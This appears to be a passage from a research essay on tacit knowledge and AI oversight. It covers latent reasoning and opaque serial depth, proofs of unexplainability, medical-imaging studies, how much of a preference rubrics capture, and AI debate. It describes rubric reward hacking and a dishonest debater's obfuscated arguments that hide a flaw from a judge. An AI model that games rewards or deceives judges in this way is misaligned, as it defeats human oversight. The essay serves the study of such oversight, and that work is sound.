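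Opaque serial depth, a measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2026, is one way to compare designs. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes it as the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written word. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to disclose how much latent reasoning their designs allow.

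Outsiders currently have to rely mostly on press reports. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* said that a technique used in Astra, reportedly recurrent depth, would make the model reveal less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that this, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Later that month, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how models work, was still treating the design as a rumour. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater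 control over its chain of thought.

Whatever the design, Astra can do much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could. Researchers measure this ability by a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks the model gets right half the time when it is prevented from writing any reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5's time horizon was a little over three minutes. According to a summary of the study from MATS, a research training programme, the horizon had doubled roughly every year and might pass 25 minutes by 2030.

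A few months later, the UK AI Security Institute measured 30.9 minutes for Astra on maths problems, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two studies used different tests, and the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Still, a jump of this size suggests that fewer tasks now require a model to reason in words than when Korbak and colleagues wrote. Astra may not be reasoning silently through half an hour's worth of human steps, because a model trained on thousands of similar problems may recognise much of the solution at once, as an experienced chick sexer recognises a chick's sex.

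## Is any knowledge impossible to put into words?

A language model's weights are a finite list of numbers. Together with the program that runs them, they describe exactly how the model works. A person could in principle read this description aloud, though reading 32 billion weights at one per second would take about a thousand years.

People who say that a model's knowledge cannot be put into words must mean that the description is too long to use or needs concepts the listener lacks, since some description always exists. The two problems are connected, because a new concept often makes a description shorter. Listing the brightness of every pixel in a photograph of a chick would take many pages. "The bead bulges" takes three words, but it only helps someone who knows what the bead is.

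### An argument from the failure of expert systems

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues that the barrier is deeper than this, mainly through a proof by contradiction.

1. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of rules that people can read and that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
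3. A set of readable rules amounts to an expert system.
4. Forty years of experience have shown that expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. So no set of readable rules can cover everything a language model does, which contradicts the first step.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones nobody can explain, since expert systems already had the explainable ones.

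The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. The rule sets people have written were weaker than language models, but step 5 holds only if every possible rule set is weaker, including those nobody has thought of. By the same reasoning, a farmer in 1900 could have wrongly concluded that there was no rule for sexing day-old chicks.

A language model's own arithmetic is a set of rules that matches the model exactly. Each step is simple enough for a schoolchild to follow, such as multiplying two numbers or adding the result to a third. Cheng could reply that people can't read billions of such rules as a whole. That's true, but then the claim is only that a complete explanation would be too long. The history of expert systems is no longer evidence for that claim, because what limited those systems was the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

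The conclusion also goes further than the argument supports. Even if no readable set of rules covers everything a model does, people may still be able to explain many of its valuable abilities one at a time. Researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of adding 36 and 59, which nobody had written down, and then described it in a few sentences. Cheng accepts that such partial explanations are useful for science and safety.

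### Does Gödel's theorem stop a model explaining itself?

Cheng also argues that a model cannot fully explain itself, citing Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Cheng takes the theorem to mean that a complex enough formal system cannot fully describe itself from within.

Gödel's theorem is about what can be proved, not what can be described. For any consistent system that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list, some statements in the system's language can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Gödel's proof depends on the system being able to describe itself. It assigns numbers to formulas and proofs, so that statements about numbers can also be statements about the system's own proofs. Programmers can also write programs that print their own complete code. A language model is not a set of axioms, so applying the theorem to one would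 take a further argument.

Cheng cites a 2024 paper by Ma and colleagues for the machine learning version of this argument. But as Cheng describes it, their result is that a powerful enough learning algorithm must be uninterpretable "when facing certain objects". Overseers would need to know whether those objects include anything that matters to their oversight.

People can test a larger system's explanation of a smaller one without understanding the larger system. This answers Cheng's objection that someone would then have to explain the larger system, and so on without end. If a second model's explanation were that Haiku works out the last digit separately, researchers could check by tampering with the component responsible. Models often explain themselves badly, as the experiments with Macbeth's condos showed, but their reports improved with training, which could not have happened if the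 barrier were logical.

### Continuous skills and discrete words

Cheng's more interesting argument uses Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who carves oxen with great skill. Cheng lists seven things that Ding's best cut depends on, including the angle of the wrist, the gap between the bones and the wear on the blade. The best value of each depends on all the others. Cheng thinks such knowledge is tacit because it consists of continuous variables that affect one another, whereas words and rules are discrete. If so, writing it down would be impossible in principle, not just laborious.

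But words and symbols can describe variables that depend on one another. Polanyi's bicycle formula, for example, relates speed, lean and the radius of the turn. Cheng counts mathematical formulas as discrete tools, and they are made of separate symbols, but they can describe continuous quantities.

When nobody knows the formula, an approximate description is still possible. Cheng compares this to copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles, which can get smaller and smaller but never become the painting. Cheng also admits that a thick enough manual could in theory describe anything. The obstacle is then length again, which is the explanation Cheng wanted to replace. The painting comparison also fits language models poorly, because digital hardware stores every number to a limited precision, so small enough tiles would copy the model exactly.

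The cost in length can be enormous, though. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, works out how long a description may need to be if it is simply a table of values. Suppose a skill turns d inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, into one output, and the output never changes by more than L times the distance that the inputs move. Divide the range of each input into m equal parts and record one output for each combination. To keep the error to at most δ, it is enough that

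m ≥ L√d / (2δ)

and the table then has mᵈ entries. With L = 1 and an error of 0.05, a skill with one input needs 10 entries. Cook Ding's seven inputs need 27 parts each, or about 10 billion entries. Halving the error raises this to more than a trillion.

However, a table is a very wasteful way to describe a function. Under the same assumptions, a table with five inputs would have over 6 million entries, but Macbeth's choice of condo also has five inputs and can be described with only five weights and a sum. Rao says another theorem confirms that such explosive growth is unavoidable, but the minimum length in that theorem grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Some irregular functions do need something like the full table, while others have a pattern that allows a short description, if anyone can find it.

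Cheng is right that someone who has only an approximate description may not know whether it leaves out something essential, and that matters to an overseer.

### What the complexity gap theorem proves

Cheng also cites Rao's "Complexity Gap Theorem", which says that an explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere. Rao treats both the model f and the explanation g as functions that turn an input into an output. The complexity of a function, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem is that

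if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

where c is a fixed constant. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that g matched f on every input. Then the short program for g would also compute f, so f would be no more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption. It follows that a perfect explanation has to be as complex as the model.

The theorem is correct but weaker than it seems. The "at least one input" could be gibberish that nobody will ever type. The model's shortest program may also be far shorter than its list of weights. If a network with a billion weights had learned to add perfectly and nothing else, one line of code would explain it completely. No general method exists for calculating K, so nobody knows how much shorter a description of a real model could be.

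Rao points out that random functions are the worst case. If coin tosses decided every output, any description much shorter than the full list of outputs would get many of them wrong. The nearest thing in a language model may be memorised facts that follow no rule, such as telephone numbers. A model can often state these, so knowledge that cannot be compressed can still be put into words.

Rao concludes from results like these that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. This may be true of explanations that have to cover everything a model does. But someone who has been refused a loan wants an explanation of that one decision. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) calls this local explainability. Rao accepts that local explanations can be much simpler than global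 ones, and the complexity gap theorem does not rule out a short, accurate explanation of any particular decision.

It doesn't guarantee a useful one either. "The answer was no" is short and accurate, but it explains nothing. A useful explanation also includes what would have changed the answer, so it has to hold for similar cases, and someone has to test how far it does. It may still be too long. For small changes to one photograph, a network may behave much as if it were adding up weighted inputs, as in Macbeth's choices, but with a weight for each of a million pixels. To explain that to a person, someone has to find features that people can name.

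### Telling sex from the retina

Eye doctors routinely examine photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but they didn't know that these photographs reveal a patient's sex. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on images from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell men's eyes from women's with an AUC of 0.97. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs* later reported an AUC of 0.93 for another network. These networks can only classify images, so any explanation had to come from people.

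Poplin and colleagues made attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. When the prediction was sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but they did not show which features of the disc indicate sex. The maps also came from smaller, less accurate networks than those behind the main result.

In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out which visible features distinguish male eyes from female ones. They trained their own network on a much smaller set of photographs of healthy eyes. They then highlighted the areas it relied on, and altered photographs until the network rated them more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper.

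The researchers used these pictures to draw up 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes differ. They measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs, and nine differed significantly in the expected direction. When they tested those nine on another 400 photographs, five held up, though all five differences are small. In men, the area around the optic disc is darker, and the network of blood vessels has more branches, more branching points and a greater total length. The vessels also cover more of one quarter of the retina.

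The researchers then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists in about 15 minutes, using a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Before the training, the ophthalmologists picked the man's eye from a pair 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Afterwards they were right 65.9% of the time. Thirty-one people with no experience of retinal images improved by the same amount, so the ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas had not helped them. Delavari and colleagues compare this to the one-page lesson in chick sexing.

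Other researchers started from features that eye doctors already knew how to measure, such as the shape of the optic disc and the paths of the vessels. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) reports that a formula combining these features reached an AUC of 0.78 for young adults. The ophthalmologists' scores can be compared directly with an AUC because they chose between the two images in a pair.

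| Who or what judged the photographs | AUC or equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 0.52 |
| Ophthalmologists after 15 minutes of training | 0.66 |
| The network of Delavari and colleagues, on photographs from Vancouver | 0.73 |
| Formula combining named features | 0.78 |
| The network of Poplin and colleagues | 0.97 |

The studies used different photographs, so the comparison is rough. Still, people seem to have put a good part of the difference between men's and women's retinas into words, while the best networks can detect a lot more.

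Delavari and colleagues suggest that people learned everything extracted from their network. This is plausible but hard to confirm. The practice pairs came with feedback, and novices can learn to judge mammograms from feedback alone, so the descriptions may not explain all of the learning. The statistical tests show that men's and women's eyes differ in these five ways, but not that the network used those differences. An earlier version of the study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), used a different network design and reported the same five features.

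The rest of the signal is still largely unexplained. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) compares the situation to chess, where a program finds the best move and professionals have to work out why it is good. In 2025, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* found that networks could also identify patients' sex from retinas damaged by diabetes. It suggests that these eyes may also differ between the sexes in ways that healthy eyes do not.

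### Telling race from an X-ray

Researchers have had more trouble explaining how networks predict patients' race from X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social rather than a biological category. Their networks predicted it from X-rays with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. Radiologists generally believe that predicting race from X-rays is almost impossible.

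The researchers tested several possible explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up, made little difference. Which part of the image the network was given also mattered little, since one ninth of it was usually enough. The networks still did well even on some images that the researchers had filtered until they could not recognize them as X-rays.

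Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature responsible. They acknowledged that a combination of many features might be partly responsible, which tests of one feature at a time could miss. Disease also seems to play some part, because a network they trained on data in which diseases were equally common in each group had an AUC of only 0.75.

Researchers have since found part of the answer, much of which seems to lie in how the images are made. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, found that a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey carries information about race, even with the anatomy discarded. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the technical conditions under which an X-ray is taken affect the prediction. Something similar may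 happen with heart scans. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) found that networks could still predict race from MRI images after researchers removed the heart, but did poorly on images cropped tightly around it. The networks seemed to rely on fat under the skin and on flaws in the image.

Gichoya and colleagues had found that their networks still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, and they presumed that staff imaged patients in the same way regardless of race. The later results cast doubt on that presumption, because imaging conditions can vary between patients even on the same machine.

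AI models can now help search for such explanations. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that describes in words how two large sets of X-rays differ. One part looks at 20 images from each set and proposes differences, such as "more fluid around the lungs". Another checks each proposal against all the images and scores it by how much better it fits one set than the other. The first part then uses the best proposals to start the next round. When the researchers used the system to compare X-rays from different racial groups, they concluded that models tell the groups apart by differences in how the images were taken, not by anatomy.

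This agrees with the earlier work, but it is not strong evidence on its own. On 57 pairs of image sets where the researchers already knew the main difference, the system's first choice was right 47% of the time, and only 23% of the time on the hardest pairs. It can also propose only differences that its component models can put into words, which might not include a slight shift in the balance of greys.

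Researchers don't yet know how much of the networks' accuracy these technical conditions explain. Much of what they have found, like the skewness of a mammogram, doesn't help a radiologist looking at the image, but an engineer can use it. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* also reports that correcting for these conditions made diagnostic models less likely to miss disease in underserved patient groups.

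## How much of a judgment is lost when it is reduced to stated criteria?

Whether a short story is gripping or a proof is elegant depends on what people think, unlike whether a photograph of a retina comes from a man or a woman. AI developers often train models for work that depends on such opinions by writing down criteria and rewarding outputs that meet them. The training doesn't reward any part of the judgment that the criteria leave out.

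Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure that missing part. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. People had already made these judgments outside the study, for example when a conference accepted a paper or readers upvoted a story on Reddit. In each of the collection's 42 tasks, a computer has to predict from the text whether people preferred it. Only 28 tasks have all the results needed for the main comparison.

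### Three ways to predict a preference

The researchers compared three predictors.

1. The first uses only programs. One program checks whether a change to some code breaks any test that the code used to pass.
2. The second adds written criteria. A language model reads each text and scores it on criteria such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning", and a smaller model learns how to combine the scores.
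3. The third, called the full model, is a Llama model with 8 billion weights that learns directly from the texts and the outcomes. One version also receives the criterion scores, and the researchers report whichever version did better.

The verifiability gap is the second predictor's AUC minus the first's. It measures what people can state but a program cannot check. The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus the second predictor's. It measures what a trained model predicts but stated criteria do not.

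For story upvotes, the three AUCs were 0.609, 0.665 (the criteria) and 0.792 (the full model). The criteria beat guessing (0.5) by 0.165, which is 57% of the full model's margin of 0.292. The remaining 0.127, or 43%, is the articulability gap. These percentages cover only the preference that the full model could predict, not everything readers liked about the stories.

### Finding criteria and removing shortcuts

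A gap means little if the criteria are poor. In the main search, a language model looked at preferred and rejected texts, proposed criteria that might separate them, and tried again on the cases it got wrong. The researchers also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guides and community rules. They had a language model reword each criterion until the judge applied it reliably.

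The gap can also be too large if the full model has learned a shortcut. In one task, the researchers first downloaded prize-listed stories from live websites and the rest from an archive. Where a page came from predicted which stories were prize-listed with an AUC of 0.90. After the researchers fetched every story from the archive, the AUC fell to 0.50. They withdrew a task on patents because they had added a document to the input for only one of the two outcomes, which revealed the answer.

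They looked for subtler shortcuts by shuffling the words of each text. A criterion such as "builds suspense" should no longer predict upvotes after shuffling, so if it still does, it is probably measuring length or vocabulary. They also compared texts of similar length, topic or date, and asked a language model whether each feature concerned the quality of the work or only its circumstances. They then deleted the shortcuts from the texts, compared only texts with similar shortcuts, or subtracted the shortcuts' estimated effect from the predictions.

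When the researchers subtracted the effects of every shortcut they had identified, the full model stayed ahead of the criteria on only three of 13 tasks, including story upvotes and paper citations. They consider this test too harsh, because a longer story may also be a better one, so subtracting the effect of length could remove some real quality. That objection is fair, but the gaps on the other ten tasks are still less certain. Even for stories, the time of posting and place in the thread predicted upvotes better than the full model did. Among stories at similar places in the thread, the full model's lead over the criteria was about 30% smaller.

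### Estimating the criteria nobody found

The researchers estimated the value of undiscovered criteria with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. If most of the animals in today's trap already have tags from earlier ones, few are still uncaught. Here the "animals" are criteria. Let μ be the share of proposals in the last round of searching that nobody had made before, and let G be the AUC that the search has added so far. Then

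value of criteria not yet found ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the last round produces 50 proposals and 20 are new, so μ is 0.4. The search has raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.70, so G is 0.03. The criteria found so far make up an estimated 60% of what the search tends to propose. If the other 40% add no more in proportion, they can raise the AUC by at most 0.03 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.02, to 0.72. A full model with an AUC of 0.78 would still be 0.06 ahead.

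The bound assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first, so one excellent criterion that the search almost never proposes would invalidate it. The formula also gives zero whenever the search has produced no gain, even if most criteria are still undiscovered.

To test the bound, the researchers simulated stopping each search early and checked whether the later gains stayed within it. According to a footnote, they did in all 30 tests, but the appendix reports that they did in only 18. The bound held more often when the search had run for at least three rounds, in 13 of 16 tests. When the researchers added criteria from three methods published by other teams, predictions improved by more than the bound allowed on ten of 13 tasks. So the bound is a rough guide to what the same search would find if it continued, but it does not limit what a different search could find.

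### Which judgments fit into criteria?

Stated criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in peer review, creative writing and humour. These are typical figures for whole fields, and criteria can capture much less on single tasks. For example, they missed 28% of the predictable preference about which code changes a project accepts, and 26% of the predictable preference in votes on mathematics answers.

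| What the predictors had to predict | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share captured by criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which programming answer wins a bounty | 0.739 | 0.787 | 0.811 | 92% |
| Whether a US agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Upvotes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Votes for mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
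| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Upvotes for stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

The paper's introduction groups humour with the less articulable fields, then calls it "highly articulable". Both descriptions fit humour's median of 85%, which is at the top of the lower group. The researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields, but criteria such as misdirection worked well. Programs alone captured only about 30%, so people can say what makes a joke good much better than they can write a program to check it.

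Stated criteria captured the most when experts picked a few winners and the least when crowds voted. For research papers, they captured 64% of the predictable preference for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Across the 28 tasks, the gap they left tended to grow with the number of people behind each judgment (a rank correlation of 0.46). Spangher and colleagues think this fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. But the number of judges mostly depends on the type of judgment. One person awards a bounty, for example, while a crowd upvotes a story. It is therefore hard to tell whether the number of judges or the type of judgment matters.

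A crowd may also combine groups with different standards. One task pooled moderators' decisions to remove posts from four Reddit forums, mostly about books and long-form writing. The criteria reached an AUC of 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. When the same criteria were fitted to each forum separately, their AUC was between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of the gap had therefore come from disagreement between forums, each of which might have been able to state its own standards. Splitting eight other tasks by subfield did not help, so disagreement between groups can't explain most of the gaps.

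### Would a better writer of criteria close the gap?

No expert wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for this study, and an expert's rubric might have captured more. Biederman and Shiffrar needed only a page to teach much of what chick sexers had learned over years, so perhaps a good editor could do the same for stories. The study partly supports this objection. When the researchers added the other teams' criteria and allowed for those still undiscovered, the average gap on 13 tasks fell from 38% to 21% of the predictable preference. For story upvotes, it fell from 43% to 27%, and on two of the 13 tasks it essentially disappeared.

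A better predictor could widen the gap between the full model and the stated criteria again. The model tested has 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and on several tasks it was still improving as it got more training data. It was also given only part of what people judge. When it predicted from the abstract whether a conference would accept a paper, its AUC was 0.777, while the ratings of half the paper's reviewers gave an AUC of 0.881.

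Some of the missing knowledge may be hard to turn into criteria. Two people read texts that the criteria had misjudged and noticed clear writing, twists and novelty, but a judge that reads one text at a time has little to compare it with. When the researchers had the judge check whether jokes were cheap or overused, it marked 99% of them that way. For citations, 46% of the gap closed when the researchers gave the criteria-based predictor information about how similar papers had done, which a longer rubric would not have supplied.

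Another experiment suggests that "articulability gap" is a slightly misleading name. A language model described each story in 60 words without seeing the votes or the criteria, and the researchers trained a predictor on the descriptions alone. It reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the whole stories and 0.665 for the criteria. So most of what the criteria had missed could be put into words, as a description of the story. But nobody had put into words how to get from the description to a verdict, which the predictor learned from examples. An overseer could likewise get a good description of a piece of work and still not know why the work is good.

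Spangher and colleagues decline to call the gap tacit knowledge, because they ruled out only some of the other explanations. The study also measures people's preferences, not what a model knows about its own judgments, and the researchers did not ask the full model to explain itself. However, when they asked the judge directly whether a paper would be highly cited, its answers had an AUC of 0.835, compared with 0.724 from programs and criteria. Its overall verdict seems to have used information that its scores on the criteria did not convey. But it may have recalled famous papers from its training data, and its direct verdicts on stories did worse than the criteria.

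### When the criteria become the target

Relying on criteria leads to choices that match people's judgments less often than the full model's do. Among stories written for the same prompt, the full model's top choice was one that readers had upvoted in 73% of cases, compared with 67% for the criteria-based predictor and 54% for a random pick. In mathematics, the top choice was an accepted answer in 57%, 50% and 42% of cases, respectively.

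The researchers also tested the effect of selecting AI-written text by stated criteria. Several language models wrote candidates for each prompt, and the two predictors ranked these together with some human-written ones. According to the main text, the full model's top choices reached about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking, while the criteria-based predictor's top choices reached only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. Spangher and colleagues conclude from this that optimising stated criteria moves a preference model away from the unstated part of the preference. They compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

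The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The appendix gives much closer figures, the 71st and 69th percentiles, and the order was reversed for mathematics answers. The researchers did not ask people which of the generated texts they preferred, or train a model to satisfy the criteria.

Developers do train models that way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

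r(x, y) = Σ wₖ × s(cₖ, x, y)

where s is the response's score on criterion cₖ and wₖ is that criterion's weight. Anything missing from the list in effect has a weight of zero, so training can sacrifice it for a tiny gain on something listed. The list may also be lopsided. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that most of the weight in the rubrics it examined went to things a response should contain, and less to things it should avoid. A model can then score higher by listing relevant facts without checking them, or by adding a stock disclaimer.

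Rubrics can still be better than the alternatives. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that rubrics brought models closer to human preferences, and *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) found that training on rubrics written by experts produced substantial gains. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that a reward model that gives only one overall score can't reliably tell excellent responses from good ones, so the model in training learns the reward model's quirks. People can also read a rubric and argue about it.

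Stated criteria may also hold up better over time than a learned preference. When Spangher and colleagues retrained the full model on press releases from up to 2021, it did worse than the criteria at predicting which later releases news outlets would pick up. In the same kind of test, the full model's lead almost disappeared for jokes but mostly held up for peer review and BBC news. Replacing a rubric with a learned preference may therefore recover some unstated judgment, but it can also bring in shortcuts and passing fashions that nobody can see by reading the model's weights.

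The researchers recommend measuring the gap first, then using rubrics where it is small and considering more human involvement where it is large. This is sensible where there are thousands of past decisions to learn from, but overseers of a new kind of task will rarely have them.

Developers also train models on constitutions, which are written statements of the principles a model should follow. The study did not test judgments about honesty or safety, so it doesn't show how much of a constitution's intended meaning gets lost. But people can disagree about how to apply even less ambitious written rules. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. The inspectors disagreed less when they reviewed one another's work, but adding more rules did not help. A developer could similarly supplement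 a constitution with examples of how people decided difficult cases.

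## What happens to debate when the better answer rests on intuition?

When written criteria leave out part of a judgment, a developer can have two AI models argue about each case instead. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it AI safety via debate. One model gives an answer and defends it, the other attacks it, and a judge who knows less than either decides which wins. The judge is a person or, in many experiments, a weaker model. Training rewards the winner, so the models should learn to give answers that hold up against an equally able critic.

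Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model responds by tracing through the function step by step. The critic says that one step relies on a library of existing code that doesn't behave the way the model assumes. The model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one installed. The judge now only has to check which version is installed, and doesn't have to understand the whole program.

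Debate could save the judge a huge amount of work. Suppose every claim rests on ten smaller ones, and those on ten more, for six levels. Verifying everything would take a million checks at the bottom level. But if the critic can always point to a false claim, the debate follows a single path down and the judge makes one check. Irving and colleagues proved that, with debaters of unlimited computing power, a judge could settle questions far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

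Debate works only if the defender can break its reasons into claims that a judge can check and if the critic can tell which claim is false. Both may be impossible when a debater's knowledge is tacit.

### Two ways of knowing

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. The researchers chose judges who reasoned well but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. At first, dishonest debaters won by dodging questions, so the researchers made both sides state definite claims and argue about one at a time. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous words and decided later what they had meant, so the researchers had a teammate who had not seen the later debate explain the earlier statement. With AI models, one could question a saved copy of the debater instead. These changes helped but left a more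 basic problem unsolved.

Barnes and Christiano hypothesised that there are broadly two ways to know something. People can reason step by step, as in logic or a calculation, or they can learn from data and generalise, as chick sexers do after handling thousands of birds. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning. Barnes and Christiano had hoped it could also cover much of what models learn from data, because there might be a long argument for the same conclusion that people could follow one step at a time, even if the model didn't reach its answer that way.

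*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that learning from data is probably a more important source of AI's advantage over people than greater computation. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the advantage came from computation. No physical computer is likely to solve the worst cases of certain hard problems efficiently, so when a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve one of these problems, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. If this is right, debate may be least useful for the knowledge that people most want from AI.

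### A flaw that nobody can find

The remaining problem in the human debates was the obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct one.

Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. A critic who doesn't know whether A is true can be certain that one of the claims is false without knowing which. The debater then splits each claim in a similar way, using new statements. There are now four claims, and still exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

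The debater looks for a claim that an honest person might make and that would support the answer. The claim must also have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After doing this enough times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that the false answer follows easily from them.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, in which the debaters disagree about whether the number RSA-2048 has any factors. This 617-digit number is the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find.

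- **The honest debater** says it does. A standard test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The debater runs the test and supports it with a proof in two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is reliable.
- **The dishonest debater** says it doesn't. This debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.

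The honest debater knows that at least one of the dishonest claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could always identify a false claim could find a factor by picking the half that contains one, splitting it again, and repeating this about 2,000 times. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but it's impossible to say which.

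However far down the debate goes, the judge hears much the same from both sides. One debater says a step is correct, and the other says it has a small chance of being wrong. The steps the judge checks are always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in a short proof, so failing to find a factor means very little. The physics debates were more worrying because, as far as the researchers could tell, they could construct dishonest arguments that looked just like honest ones for every question they had been studying.

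They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check properly or would take many errors to overturn. They also believe that many important decisions have no such argument supporting them.

### When experience is the only evidence

An honest expert may well suspect that an argument is obfuscated but have difficulty convincing the judge. In a comment on the report, Barnes imagines an expert who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy while another is cleaner. Barnes thinks debate probably doesn't work very well for this kind of knowledge, which people gain by finding patterns in data.

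Intuition can matter even when the question has an explicit proof. Knowing where an argument is likely to go wrong is a skill, like knowing which move to try next in a proof, and the expert may be unable to explain it. A debate can therefore fail because the critic's knowledge is tacit, even if everything the defender says is clear.

Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write out an argument that shows a layperson it is 90% likely. One reason is that experts have concepts that keep their arguments short, and the same arguments become very long without them. Another is that experts trust these concepts because of their track record, not because they have derived them from simpler principles.

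The honest arguments in the physics debates show how hard it is to do without such shortcuts. The researchers wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each partial argument already contained around 30 claims. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, judges often needed to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. Even that might not be enough, because if a conclusion needs 30 independent claims and each is 99% likely, the chance that all are true is only 74%.

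The point about 90% confidence is the researchers' impression, not a measurement. The gap may sometimes be smaller than it looks, as the one-page lesson in chick sexing showed. But someone had to discover what to write on that page, and a debater can't count on doing that during a debate.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a format called prover-estimator debate, in which the critic doesn't have to find the false claim. One model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The prover then breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the debate continues with those.

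In each round, the scoring compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the claim's parts. The prover gains points if the implied probability differs from the earlier one in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction. Later rounds count for more, and in the last round human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

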